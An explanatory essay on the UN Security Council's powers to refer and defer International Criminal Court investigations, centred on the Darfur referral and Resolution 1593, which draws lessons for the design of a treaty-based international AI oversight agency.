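# The UN Security Council's Powers over the International Criminal Court as a Model for an AI Agency

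## The Court, the Council and the two clauses that connect them

The International Criminal Court (ICC, or the Court) is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression (the use of armed force by one state against another). Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, dates from July 1998 and came into force on 1 July 2002, after 60 states had ratified it. The Court is not part of the United Nations, but two clauses of the Rome Statute tie it to the UN Security Council (the Council), the 15-member body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Article 13(b) lets the Council start an investigation, and Article 16 lets it suspend one for 12 months at a time.

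These clauses are a possible precedent for the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI). Various proposals would have states create an agency by treaty to inspect AI development and judge compliance with agreed limits. No such agency exists. Anyone drafting a treaty for one would have to decide, as the Rome negotiators did for the Court, whether the Council should be able to open the agency's inquiries and whether it should be able to suspend them.

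### What the Court does and whom it can reach

The International Criminal Court can try people, but not states or companies. According to *The crimes*, the Court's introduction to its work, the Prosecutor's office investigates, and 18 judges in three divisions issue warrants, conduct trials and hear appeals. The judges can impose up to 30 years in prison or, in exceptional cases, a life sentence. The member states meet at least once a year as the Assembly of States Parties, which elects the judges and the Prosecutor and approves the budget. The Court takes a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely, a principle called complementarity.

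The Court has no police force, so it depends on states to arrest suspects, hand them over and freeze their assets, and states do not always cooperate. In 2023 it issued a warrant against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, over the alleged unlawful deportation of children from occupied Ukraine. Tajikistan, then a member, received him in 2025 without arresting him. The Court criticised Tajikistan for this in March 2026, and in November the country began the one-year process of leaving, as The Straits Times' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) recounts. The Court had 125 member states at that point, including Tajikistan and six others that were also leaving.

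Unlike its immediate predecessors, the Court is separate from the UN. The Council created the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and for Rwanda in the 1990s under its own powers. *Maintaining the Independence of the International Criminal Court* (Kim, 2011) stresses that the Court rests instead on the voluntary consent of the states that joined it. A cooperation agreement links the Court and the UN, and UN officials treat the Court as a partner. In November 2026, after the leaders of the United States, China and Russia had jointly declared that the Court and other international bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction", a UN spokesperson pointed to that agreement and asked member states to support the Court's work, according to *UN defends International Criminal Court as 'crucial' for international justice* (News, 2026).

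The Court's ordinary jurisdiction rests on the consent of states. A state that joins accepts the Court's jurisdiction over the treaty's crimes. Under Article 12 of the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021), the Court can act if the crime took place on a member's territory or if the accused is a member's national. A state outside the treaty can also accept the Court's jurisdiction over particular events by making a declaration, as Côte d'Ivoire did in 2003. No other connection is enough, so the Court has no jurisdiction under Article 12 merely because a member state holds the suspect in custody or because the victims were its citizens.

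The nationality link lets the Court follow a member's citizens abroad. When the Prosecutor received complaints about the conduct of British nationals in Iraq, which is not a member, the Court had jurisdiction over them because the United Kingdom is. According to Klamberg (2016), an article-by-article commentary on the treaty, the Prosecutor declined to open an investigation in 2006 because he judged the matter not grave enough. The territorial link causes far more friction because it exposes citizens of states that never joined. Russia is outside the Court, but Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction, so Putin can face a warrant. Israel is also outside, and the Court has issued warrants for its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged crimes in Gaza. The United States has long objected to an investigation, since closed, that touched on American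 personnel in Afghanistan.

The negotiators foresaw this. Germany wanted the Court to have universal jurisdiction, reasoning that many states already had the right to try these crimes wherever they happened and could pass that right to a common court. The United States wanted to require the consent of the accused person's own state in every case except a referral by the Council. That exception is significant because the United States could veto any referral it disliked. China, Russia, India, Iran and Israel were among the states that took similar positions in favour of a narrow Court. Article 12 was a compromise between the two camps, which states such as the United Kingdom and Korea helped to shape.

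The negotiators went further in protecting non-party states when the crime is aggression. Unless the Council refers the matter, the Court cannot try aggression committed by a non-party state's nationals or on its territory. Even where members are involved, the Prosecutor must first check whether the Council has found that an act of aggression took place. If the Council makes no finding within six months, the Prosecutor may go ahead with the judges' authorisation.

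### Three ways to start an investigation

Jurisdiction only makes an investigation possible. Somebody still has to set one in motion, and Article 13 of the Rome Statute provides three routes:

- A member state can refer a situation to the Prosecutor. A situation is a whole set of events bounded by place and time, as opposed to a case against a named person. The investigations in Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali, Palestine, Venezuela and Ukraine began this way, as did two in the Central African Republic.
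- The Council can refer a situation. It has done so for Darfur, in Sudan, and for Libya.
- The Prosecutor can act on his or her own initiative, but must first persuade a panel of judges, the Pre-Trial Chamber, that there is a reasonable basis to proceed. This is how the investigations in Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, Georgia, Burundi, Afghanistan, Bangladesh/Myanmar and the Philippines started.

According to the International Criminal Court, the Prosecutor opens an investigation after a Council referral only if the legal criteria are met.

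The third route can take a case to trial without the Council. The Prosecutor began the investigation that led to the case against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, and the Court set his trial to open on 30 November 2026. But Article 12's test of territory or nationality applies to cases brought by the Prosecutor or member states, and not to those the Council refers. If a government outside the treaty commits atrocities against its own people on its own soil, and refuses to accept the Court's jurisdiction, the Court can act only on a Council referral. Klamberg describes this as the one point at which the treaty lets the Court pierce the sovereignty of a state that has not consented.

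### How the Council decides

Ten of the Council's 15 members are elected for two-year terms. The other five, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent. Each member has one vote. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain and let the others adopt it, as the United Nations' *Voting system* explains.

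A September 2026 vote unrelated to the Court shows how the rule works. The United States proposed extending UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran. Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* that the draft won 11 votes, two more than it needed, but failed because Russia and China voted against it. A draft can also fail without a veto. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a note on Council procedure, describes a draft that the United States and Australia opposed while five other members abstained. The American "no" did not count as a veto because the draft had only eight votes in favour, one short, and would have failed anyway. Any seven members can therefore defeat a proposal by withholding their support, even if none of them is a permanent member.

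Both of the Council's powers over the Court require it to act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, which opens that chapter, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, and recommends or decides how to respond (United Nations, 2016). Article 25 commits all UN members to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, so a Chapter VII decision can bind a state that voted against it or had no seat on the Council. The Council can use this power to order a state outside the Rome Statute to cooperate with the Court, which the Court cannot do by itself.

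Article 25, however, binds only UN members, and the Court is not one. The Court's duty to stop when the Council asks comes from Article 16 of the Rome Statute, its founding treaty. An AI agency founded on its own treaty would be in the same position. The Council could put pressure on the agency's members through the Charter, but the agency itself would owe the Council only what its treaty required.

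The Council can direct the Court, but only two of the five states with a veto, France and the United Kingdom, are members of the Court. When France joined in 2000, it declared that for up to seven years it would not accept the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its nationals or on its territory, an option the treaty then offered to new members. The United States signed the Rome Statute but never ratified it, and China never joined, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Szexuális zaklatás a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróság irodájában* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report. Russia signed in 2000 and told the UN in 2016 that it did not intend to become a party, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin*.

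So three governments can help send other countries' leaders to a court whose authority over their own leaders they reject. On 9 October 2026 the United States, which had already sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors, imposed sanctions on the Court as a whole. It allowed certain transactions to continue for six months while member states look for a way to meet its objections. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this an ultimatum and refers to media reports that some members have suggested limiting the Court's jurisdiction over nationals of non-member states, or exempting heads of state. Human Rights Watch campaigns for the Court and opposes both ideas. If the first became law, it would close much of the territorial route described above, and cases against nationals of non-member states would depend more heavily on the Council, where three of the most powerful non-member states hold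 vetoes.

### The two clauses, and two meanings of "pause"

Article 13(b) allows the Court to act where a situation "is referred to the Prosecutor by the Security Council acting under Chapter VII". Through such a referral, the Council can put a set of events before the Prosecutor even when they happened in a state that never joined the Court.

Article 16 lets the Security Council defer the Court's proceedings. If the Council requests a deferral in a Chapter VII resolution, no investigation or prosecution may be "commenced or proceeded with" for the next 12 months, and the Council can renew the request. This wording, which negotiators reached by compromise, covers proceedings that have already begun as well as those that have not.

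Using either power takes nine votes and no veto, so a single permanent member can protect a government from referral or an investigation from deferral. If the Council cannot agree, the Court continues with the cases that its ordinary jurisdiction allows.

A deferral is easy to misread in the AI field, where "pause" mostly means a halt to development, such as an order to every AI company to stop training models above a certain size for six months. That kind of pause stops the people who might be under investigation, whereas a deferral stops the investigators. The Council imposed a deferral in July 2002, when it asked the Court in Resolution 1422 not to investigate or prosecute, for 12 months, personnel serving in UN operations who came from states outside the Rome Statute. No such case was pending at the time.

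Article 16 lets the Council pause only the Court's investigations and prosecutions. Such a deferral does not require a suspect, an army or a government to stop doing anything. The Council can demand a ceasefire, but its authority to do so comes from the UN Charter and does not depend on the Court. A similar clause for an AI agency would let the Council tell the agency to stop examining a company's work, but the company could go on training its models in the meantime.

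## Referral: how the Council can start an investigation

A referral is a decision by the Council, acting under Chapter VII, to send the Prosecutor a situation in which someone appears to have committed one or more crimes within the Court's jurisdiction. It does not accuse anyone or oblige the Prosecutor to bring charges.

### From resolution to arrest warrant

Before referring a situation, the Council must find a threat to peace, as Chapter VII requires. Before the Council referred Darfur in March 2005, a UN commission of inquiry had concluded that Sudanese government forces and an allied militia, the Janjaweed, had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity there. Article 13(b) requires only that such crimes appear to have been committed, so the Council does not have to prove them.

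Once the Council adopts the resolution, Article 17 of the Relationship Agreement between the UN and the International Criminal Court requires the UN Secretary-General to send it immediately to the Prosecutor, along with any documents that may be relevant. The same article commits the Court to keeping the Council informed.

The Prosecutor then applies Article 53 of the Rome Statute. He or she must open an investigation unless there is "no reasonable basis to proceed", and considers:

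1. whether the available information gives a reasonable basis to believe that someone has committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction;
2. whether the case would be admissible, meaning that no state is genuinely dealing with it and that it is grave enough;
3. whether, even so, there are substantial reasons to believe that an investigation would not serve the interests of justice, given the gravity of the crime and the interests of victims.

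The test is the same whether a member state or the Council made the referral. The table shows how the three routes to an investigation differ for crimes other than aggression.

| | Referral by a member state | Referral by the Council | Prosecutor's own initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must judges authorise the investigation? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the state of the crime or of the accused have accepted the Court's jurisdiction? | Yes | No | Yes |
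| Must the Prosecutor first notify states, so that they can ask to handle the matter themselves? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who can ask judges to review a refusal to proceed? | The referring state | The Council | No one |

The notice in the third row gives a government an early chance to stop the Court from investigating. If the government replies within one month that it is investigating and asks the Prosecutor to defer, the Prosecutor must do so unless the judges decide otherwise. A Council referral removes this chance, but the government can still argue later, under Article 19, that a particular case is inadmissible because its own authorities are dealing with it. The Prosecutor must then suspend the investigation until the Court rules. Libya brought such a challenge in the case of Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, which followed a Council referral.

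The Prosecutor does not have to name a suspect until applying to the Pre-Trial Chamber for an arrest warrant. The application identifies the person, the alleged crimes and the evidence. Under Article 58, the judges issue a warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime and if arrest appears necessary, for example to ensure the person appears at trial. This process can take years. The Council referred Darfur on 31 March 2005, and the judges issued a warrant for Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, an alleged Janjaweed leader also known as Ali Kushayb, on 27 April 2007. He surrendered on 9 June 2020.

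### Why the Council refers a situation and not a person

The Rome Statute does not define "situation", and much of what the Court has said about the word in Council referrals comes from Abd-Al-Rahman's case. His lawyers argued that the Council could refer Sudan as a whole but not Darfur alone. They said Darfur had no legal or administrative existence in 2005 and that, by singling it out, the Council had chosen in advance which crimes the Court could examine.

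In the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the Defence ‘Exception d’incompétence’* (2021), a Pre-Trial Chamber of three judges rejected a defence challenge to the Court's jurisdiction. The judges held that credible allegations of crimes define a situation, and that a situation can be limited to a group of people as well as to a period and a place. It can cover part of a state or cross a border, and one state can contain several situations. It can also include crimes committed after the referral, if they are sufficiently linked to the crisis that prompted the referral.

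According to the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abd-Al-Rahman* (2021), Articles 13 and 14 use "situation" loosely so that the Prosecutor has enough flexibility to investigate independently and impartially. The treaty uses "case" in its provisions on the Prosecutor's own decisions. In practice, a state or the Council refers a crisis or an armed conflict, and the Prosecutor selects cases from within it.

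The Council refers whole situations rather than individuals, which protects the Court from becoming a tool against one side. If the Council could refer individuals, its members might send a rebel commander to The Hague and leave out the general whose troops fought him. A referral of the whole conflict lets the Prosecutor investigate both men. Article 54 requires the Prosecutor to cover all the relevant facts and to investigate evidence of innocence as carefully as evidence of guilt.

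The protection is incomplete because the Council still sets the boundaries of a referral. The defence was right that a referral of one region leaves out crimes in the next region, even if the same army committed them. The judges did not deny that there had been crimes elsewhere in Sudan, but they held that a referral covering only one region can be valid. The Council has also tried to exclude certain people from its referrals, as it did in the Darfur resolution.

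### What a referral adds: jurisdiction over non-party states

Council referrals are exempt from Article 12's test of territory or nationality, so they allow the Court to try people like Abd-Al-Rahman. He is Sudanese, and his alleged crimes took place in Sudan, which signed the Rome Statute in September 2000 but never ratified it. The Court therefore could not have tried him without either a referral or Sudan's consent. According to the Pre-Trial Chamber, the drafters gave the Council its referral power for cases like this one.

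Nobody is criminally responsible under the Rome Statute for conduct before it came into force on 1 July 2002, so the Council cannot use a referral to cover earlier conduct. Its referral of Darfur covered events from that date onwards.

Abd-Al-Rahman's lawyers also questioned whether it was fair to apply the treaty to a Sudanese militia leader for events in 2003, since Sudan had not joined it. Criminal courts generally cannot punish people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. The Pre-Trial Chamber thought it was enough that the treaty had defined the crimes and come into force before the events.

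The Appeals Chamber disagreed with that reasoning. The majority held that when an alleged crime took place in a non-party state, judges must look beyond the treaty to the law that applied to the accused at the time. They must ask whether a reasonable person in that position could have expected to face such charges. Abd-Al-Rahman's case met this test. He had spent much of his career as a non-commissioned officer and had commanded militia members. Sudan had ratified the Geneva Conventions, and in March 2002 its government had agreed with a rebel movement to protect civilians. The lower panel's mistake therefore did not change the result.

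One of the five, Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, reached the same result for different reasons. She pointed out that Sudan had taken part in the Rome conference and signed the treaty, whose contents were public. In her view, the Court's jurisdiction existed before any Council resolution, and the referral only triggered it and set its limits in time and place.

The majority's test limits what the Council can achieve by referral. The Council can extend the Court's reach to people in a non-party state, but it cannot hold them to rules they had no reason to expect. War crimes and crimes against humanity meet this test easily because international law already prohibited them. A treaty limit on the computing power a company may use to train an AI system would be a harder case. If an AI agency could punish people, an engineer in a non-party state could object that no law binding on him contained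 such a limit.

A referral also does not give the Court access to a non-party state's territory. Under Article 4 the Court can operate on its members' territory and, by special agreement, on the territory of other states. A non-party state that voluntarily accepts the Court's jurisdiction must cooperate fully under Article 12. But the Rome Statute imposes no such duty on a non-party state that the Council has referred, so the Council has to impose it in its resolution.

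### Where the power comes from

A referral depends on two treaties, the UN Charter and the Rome Statute. The Charter required Sudan, as a UN member, to accept the Council's decision. In the Abd-Al-Rahman appeal, the Prosecutor answered the complaint of unfairness by arguing that every UN member has consented to the Council's Chapter VII powers. But the Charter binds only UN members, so it could not give the Court jurisdiction.

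The Court's authority to act on a referral comes from Article 13(b) of its treaty. If the drafters had left that clause out, the Council could still have ordered Sudan to arrest suspects, but the Court would have had no jurisdiction to try them. The Council would have had to set up a special tribunal, as it did for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Likewise, the Council could start an inquiry by an AI agency only if the agency's treaty allowed it.

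Because the drafters were granting the power, they could attach conditions to it. The Council must act under Chapter VII, and it can refer only a situation in which crimes appear to have occurred. The Court must exercise its jurisdiction "in accordance with the provisions of this Statute". The Appeals Chamber held that the Statute applies in full after a Council referral, including the rules that give priority to genuine national proceedings.

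The judges can therefore check a referral against the treaty. Lawyers for the victims told the Pre-Trial Chamber that it had no authority to review the legality of a Council resolution. The appeal judges instead said that they might, depending on the circumstances, have to examine whether a defective paragraph in a resolution made the whole referral invalid. They cited a 1995 case in which the Yugoslavia tribunal considered whether the Council had acted lawfully in creating it. They found no defect serious enough to invalidate the Darfur referral.

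The drafters of an AI treaty could copy the referral clause, leave it out or attach stricter conditions. They could not change how the Council votes, but they could, for example, require the agency's governing board to approve each referral before an investigation began.

### What a referral does not add: control over the Prosecutor

The Prosecutor can decline to investigate after a Council referral on any of the grounds in Article 53. For instance, he could find that the matter is not grave enough, as he did with the complaints about British conduct in Iraq. If he investigates and then decides not to prosecute, he must give the judges and the Council his conclusion and reasons.

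The Council cannot force the Prosecutor to investigate or bring charges. If he declines to do either, it can ask the Pre-Trial Chamber to review his decision, but the judges may refuse. If they review it and find fault, they can only ask him to reconsider, and the decision is then his again. They have more power if he declined solely because an investigation or prosecution would not serve the interests of justice. They can then review the decision on their own initiative, and it takes effect only if they confirm it.

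The Council can also comment when someone disputes the Court's jurisdiction over a situation the Council referred. In Abd-Al-Rahman's case, the judges invited comments from the Council, the Prosecutor and the victims. Their decision mentions submissions from the Prosecutor and the victims' lawyers but none from the Council.

### The Council cannot withdraw a referral

In December 2020 the Council adopted Resolution 2559, which ended the mandate of the joint UN and African Union peacekeeping mission in Darfur. Abd-Al-Rahman's lawyers argued that this had undone the 2005 referral because the Court had lost the security and logistical support it needed to work in Sudan.

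The Pre-Trial Chamber dismissed the argument as frivolous. Resolution 2559 did not mention the referral, and its preamble reaffirmed all the Council's earlier resolutions on Sudan. The judges added more broadly that a later act cannot simply take away jurisdiction that an earlier act has triggered. They compared a referral with a state's membership. A state can leave the Rome Statute, but its withdrawal takes effect after a year at the earliest and does not end proceedings already under way.

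They applied the same principle to the Council, which "is not allowed to simply withdraw its own act". If the Council later believes an investigation endangers peace, it can only request a deferral under Article 16, which is temporary and can be vetoed.

This ruling has not been tested. The Council had not tried to cancel the referral, so the judges could have rejected the defence's argument without deciding whether the Council could cancel it. The Rome Statute does not explicitly forbid withdrawal, and the judges inferred the rule from the treaty's structure. The Appeals Chamber upheld the decision in November 2021 on the narrower ground that the defence had not shown how Resolution 2559 affected jurisdiction, and it did not rule on withdrawal.

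Even if the rule stands, it protects the Court's jurisdiction but not the help it needs from states. The Council could try to use its Charter powers to tell UN members to stop cooperating with an investigation, which could leave the Court with a valid case but no access to witnesses or suspects. An AI agency that relied on governments to let its inspectors in would be vulnerable in the same way.

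### Who pays, and what happens when states refuse to help

The Court's member states pay for most of its work. Article 115(b) of the Rome Statute also allows UN funding, particularly for costs that arise from Council referrals. The UN General Assembly must approve this funding, and Article 13 of the Relationship Agreement requires a separate arrangement to set its conditions. The Council can therefore refer a situation without any guarantee that the UN will help pay for the investigation. In the Darfur resolution, it left the cost to the Court's members.

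Abd-Al-Rahman's lawyers argued that this breached Article 115(b) and made the referral invalid. The Pre-Trial Chamber rejected the argument, saying that the member states decide on the budget and that judges have no part in it. The appeal judges also rejected it. They held that a dispute over funding has no bearing on jurisdiction, and that even an unlawful paragraph on costs would not invalidate the rest of the resolution.

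When a state does not cooperate, the Court's remedy is to report it. If the Council referred the situation, Article 87 lets the Court report to the Council both member states that fail to comply with the Court's requests and non-party states that agreed to cooperate and then did not. The Relationship Agreement requires the Council to tell the Court what action it has taken, if any, but does not require it to act.

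The Court can also choose whether to report a state that fails to cooperate. Jordan, a member of the Court, did not arrest Sudan's then president, Omar al-Bashir, when he attended an Arab League summit there, although the Court had issued warrants for his arrest over Darfur. A Pre-Trial Chamber decided to report Jordan to both the Council and the Assembly of States Parties. In May 2019 the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Court (2019) reversed that part of the decision, finding that the lower panel had used its discretion wrongly. Two of the five appeal judges disagreed.

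## The Darfur referral of 2005

In 2003 rebel groups in Darfur, a region of western Sudan, took up arms against the government, which fought back with its own forces and the Janjaweed militia. The Council referred the conflict to the Court on 31 March 2005, the first time it had used Article 13(b). The first conviction came 20 years and six months later, on 6 October 2025.

### The commission of inquiry

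In September 2004 the Council asked the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to set up a commission to investigate reports of atrocities in Darfur. He appointed five members, with Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge who had been the first president of the Yugoslavia tribunal, as chair. They visited Sudan twice and delivered their report on 25 January 2005.

The International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur (2005) started from UN estimates that 1.65 million people had fled their homes within Darfur and more than 200,000 had crossed into Chad. It found that government forces and the Janjaweed had killed and raped civilians and destroyed villages on a scale that might amount to crimes against humanity. Rebels had murdered civilians and looted, which might be war crimes, but the commission found no systematic pattern in these acts. It concluded that the government had not pursued a policy of genocide,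 because the attackers seemed to want to drive people off their land, mainly to defeat the rebellion, rather than destroy them as a group. The commission left a court to decide whether particular individuals had acted with genocidal intent.

The commission identified 51 suspects but put their names in a sealed file for a future prosecutor, partly to protect witnesses. Louise Arbour, the UN's human rights chief, gave the number when she presented the findings to the Council in February 2005, according to the UN's *Secretary-General, High Commissioner for Human Rights Call for Urgent Action*.

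The commission urged the Council to refer Darfur to the Court immediately. It rejected a new tribunal like those for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which had been slow and expensive. It also rejected a court with both Sudanese and foreign judges, because the Sudanese government would have had to agree to a court that might try its own members. The Court already existed and could start at once. The commission also thought that only the Court's authority, backed by the Council's, might compel Sudan's leaders and the rebel commanders to face investigation. The Court started quickly, but the Council's backing was much weaker than the commission had hoped.

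### The vote

The United States had concluded in 2004 that genocide was taking place in Darfur, but it preferred a special tribunal in Africa to the Court. *United Nations Security Council Votes to Refer Darfur Crimes* (Dworkin, 2005) reports that most Council members favoured the Court and that the stand-off lasted for weeks. It ended when the United States won a concession on jurisdiction over its own people and agreed to abstain.

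The Council met late in the evening of 31 March and adopted Resolution 1593 by 11 votes to none, with four abstentions. The record of the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005) lists Argentina, Benin, Denmark, France, Greece, Japan, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Tanzania and the United Kingdom in favour. The four that abstained had very different reasons:

- The United States objected to the Court trying nationals of non-party states without their consent. It let the resolution pass because it wanted to end impunity in Sudan and because the text protected Americans.
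- China wanted Sudanese courts to try the suspects. It opposed a referral without Sudan's consent and feared that one would disrupt peace talks.
- Algeria wanted the African Union to take charge and complained that the Council had barely looked at its proposal for a panel on justice and reconciliation.
- Brazil supported sending Darfur to the Court, but would not vote for the exemptions that the United States had obtained.

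Two permanent members therefore disliked the referral, and either could have vetoed it. Brazil abstained because of the exemptions that kept the United States from using its veto. Several countries that voted in favour were also unhappy with the exemptions. The Philippine ambassador said that paragraph 6, which contained the main one, was killing the Court's credibility, "softly, perhaps". Argentina hoped that such exceptions would not become standard practice. The United States called the same wording "precedent-setting" and wanted the Council to protect non-party states again.

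Sudan's ambassador, who could speak but not vote, pointed out that Sudan was not a member of the Court either. The Council had exempted people from other non-party states while subjecting Sudanese citizens to the Court. He called the Court a stick to use against weak states. His government had obvious reasons to attack the referral, but Algeria also accused the Council of double standards.

### What Resolution 1593 required

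The resolution has a preamble and nine numbered paragraphs. In the preamble, the Council found that the situation in Sudan was still a threat to international peace and security, a finding that Chapter VII requires. It also recalled Article 16 and noted the existence of agreements in which states promise not to hand over each other's nationals to the Court. The United States had made 99 of these agreements by then.

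In paragraph 1 of Resolution 1593, the Council referred the situation in Darfur since 1 July 2002 to the Prosecutor. It set no end date, so the Prosecutor could later investigate a different war there.

In paragraph 2, the Council decided that Sudan and all other parties to the conflict "shall cooperate fully" with the Court. It only urged other states to do so, while recognising that the Rome Statute placed no duty on non-party states. Members of the Court already had a duty under the Statute to arrest suspects. Kenya, a member, was therefore obliged to arrest a suspect who arrived from Sudan, but non-members such as Ethiopia or Saudi Arabia could receive him without breaching the resolution.

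Paragraphs 3 to 5 were milder. In paragraph 3 the Council invited the Court and the African Union to discuss practical arrangements, including holding proceedings in the region. Tanzania welcomed this, although the trial eventually took place in The Hague. In paragraphs 4 and 5 the Council encouraged the Court to support the rule of law in Darfur, and encouraged the creation of bodies such as truth and reconciliation commissions.

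Paragraph 6 contains an exemption for nationals, officials and personnel of states outside Sudan that contribute to operations there and do not belong to the Court. Only their own state may try them for anything they are alleged to have done in connection with operations authorised by the Council or the African Union, unless it expressly waives that right. For example, Rwanda and Nigeria both sent soldiers to the African Union's mission in Darfur, but only Nigeria belongs to the Court. If a Rwandan and a Nigerian soldier had killed a civilian together, the Court could have tried the Nigerian but not the Rwandan.

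Paragraph 6 goes further than a deferral under Article 16 because it never expires. The Council also appeared to rule out trials in other countries by giving the sending state exclusive jurisdiction. Denmark said it did not read the text that way, and France said its own courts would interpret the exemption. The Philippines asked whether the Council had any power to limit the Court's jurisdiction after a referral. The Court has never had to decide this, because it has not brought a case against anyone the paragraph covers.

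The commission had assumed that the UN might pay some of the cost of investigations under Article 115, but according to the library record of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1593 (2005)* (2005), the Council recognised in paragraph 7 that none of the expenses would fall on the UN. The Court's members would pay, along with any state that wanted to contribute. The American representative warned that the United States might withhold funding from any organisation that tried to change this arrangement. Nine of the Council's 15 members belonged to the Court at the time and would share the cost.

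In paragraph 8 the Council asked the Prosecutor to report within three months and every six months after that. In the last paragraph it kept the matter on its agenda.

### The suspects

The Prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, notified the Court's president of the referral on 4 April 2005, according to the ICC's *Facts regarding the situation in Darfur, Sudan* (2007). He opened an investigation in June. His office had first reviewed the commission's sealed list and thousands of documents, and interviewed more than 50 independent experts, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *From Hope to Accountability*.

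The Prosecutor has publicly brought cases against seven people:

| Suspect | Position at the time | Steps taken by the Court | Outcome by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Harun | Minister of state for the interior | Warrant, April 2007 | Still wanted |
| Ali Kushayb (Abd-Al-Rahman) | Janjaweed leader | Warrant, April 2007 | Convicted in October 2025 |
| Omar al-Bashir | President | Warrants, March 2009 and July 2010 | Still wanted, in detention in Sudan |
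| Abdel Raheem Muhammad Hussein | Defence minister | Warrant, March 2012 | Still wanted |
| Bahar Idriss Abu Garda | Rebel commander | Hearing on the charges, 2009 | Judges refused to send the case to trial in 2010 |
| Saleh Jerbo | Rebel commander | Charges confirmed, March 2011 | Died; case closed in October 2013 |
| Abdallah Banda | Rebel commander | Charges confirmed, March 2011; warrant, September 2014 | Prosecutor withdrew the charges in July 2026 |

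The judges issued seven warrants against five people, including two each for al-Bashir and Kushayb. Only Kushayb has been in the Court's custody. The three rebels came to The Hague voluntarily for the early stages of their cases, and the three senior officials never appeared.

The failed cases against rebels all concerned an attack on African Union peacekeepers at Haskanita in September 2007, which killed 12 soldiers. These cases show that the Council was not responsible for every failure. Abu Garda appeared in court, but the judges found the evidence against him too weak for a trial. The judges sent Banda to trial in 2011, but he did not return for it.

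In July 2026 the judges let the Prosecutor withdraw the charges against Banda, although they disagreed with the withdrawal. They found that the Prosecutor had not shown that the evidence had become too weak for a trial, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*, a report on the ruling. But they concluded that a fair and efficient trial was impossible when the Prosecutor refused to present the case. They left open the possibility of new charges.

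### Al-Bashir's warrants and travels

On 4 March 2009 the Court issued a warrant for al-Bashir, its first for a sitting president, on charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The judges at first refused to include genocide, but the Appeals Chamber ruled that they had demanded too much proof for that stage of a case. A second warrant, in July 2010, added genocide. This was consistent with the commission's findings, which had left open whether individuals had acted with genocidal intent.

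Sudan responded to the first warrant for President Omar al-Bashir by expelling 13 foreign aid organisations. The African Union, which had asked the Council to defer the case, decided in July 2009 that its members would not cooperate in arresting him. Around 30 of those members belonged to the Court, so the decision conflicted with their treaty duty to arrest him.

Al-Bashir kept travelling, and none of the countries he visited arrested him. He went to non-party states such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and China, which had no duty under the resolution to arrest him. He also went to members of the Court, including Chad and Kenya in 2010, Djibouti and Malawi in 2011, the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2014 and Uganda in 2016.

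South Africa came closest to arresting al-Bashir. When he attended an African Union summit in Johannesburg in June 2015, a local human rights group asked a court in Pretoria to order his arrest. The court told the government to keep him in the country while it considered the request, but he left from a military airfield before the court ordered his arrest. The legal duty to arrest him was clear enough for a South African court to enforce, but the arrest depended on officials who did not want to carry it out.

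### The immunity ruling

Governments that let al-Bashir leave had a serious legal argument. International law normally protects a serving head of state from arrest by other countries. Members of the Court give up that protection under Article 27 of the Rome Statute, but Sudan was not a member. Article 98 bars the Court from asking a state to surrender someone if that would require the state to violate another country's immunity. Jordan, which received al-Bashir in March 2017, argued that arresting him would have violated Sudan's rights.

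The Appeals Chamber rejected this on 6 May 2019. It held that heads of state have never had immunity before international courts under customary law (the unwritten rules that bind all states). Immunity also does not protect a president from arrest by a country acting at such a court's request, because that country is helping the court. The judges also held that Resolution 1593 had put Sudan under the same rules of cooperation as a member of the court, so Sudan could not rely on al-Bashir's immunity. Jordan had therefore broken its duty by failing to arrest him.

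The argument from customary law is broader, because it does not depend on a Council referral. If it is right, the president of any non-party state can face arrest in a member state once the Court issues a warrant. The narrower argument from the resolution depends on a very broad reading of the words "cooperate fully", since Resolution 1593 does not mention immunity. Earlier panels of judges had reached the same result for different reasons, which made it easier for governments to say that the law was unclear. A sentence in the resolution removing the immunity of Sudanese officials would have weakened that excuse.

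The ruling also came too late to affect al-Bashir's travels, because the Sudanese army had overthrown him less than a month earlier, on 11 April 2019.

### What the Council did about non-cooperation

The Court's judges repeatedly told the Council that states were not cooperating. They reported Sudan in 2010 for failing to arrest Harun and Kushayb. They later reported Chad, Kenya, Djibouti, Malawi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda over al-Bashir's visits. The appeal judges reversed the decision to report Jordan, partly because Jordan had tried to consult the Court and the lower panel had treated Jordan more harshly than South Africa.

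The Council took no measures against any of these states. In June 2008, before the first of those reports, it had issued a statement urging Sudan to cooperate, but attached no penalty. Prosecutors continued to brief the Council twice a year, and its members made speeches in response. In 2017 the judges found that South Africa had broken its duty to arrest al-Bashir, but chose not to report the breach, partly because earlier reports had achieved nothing.

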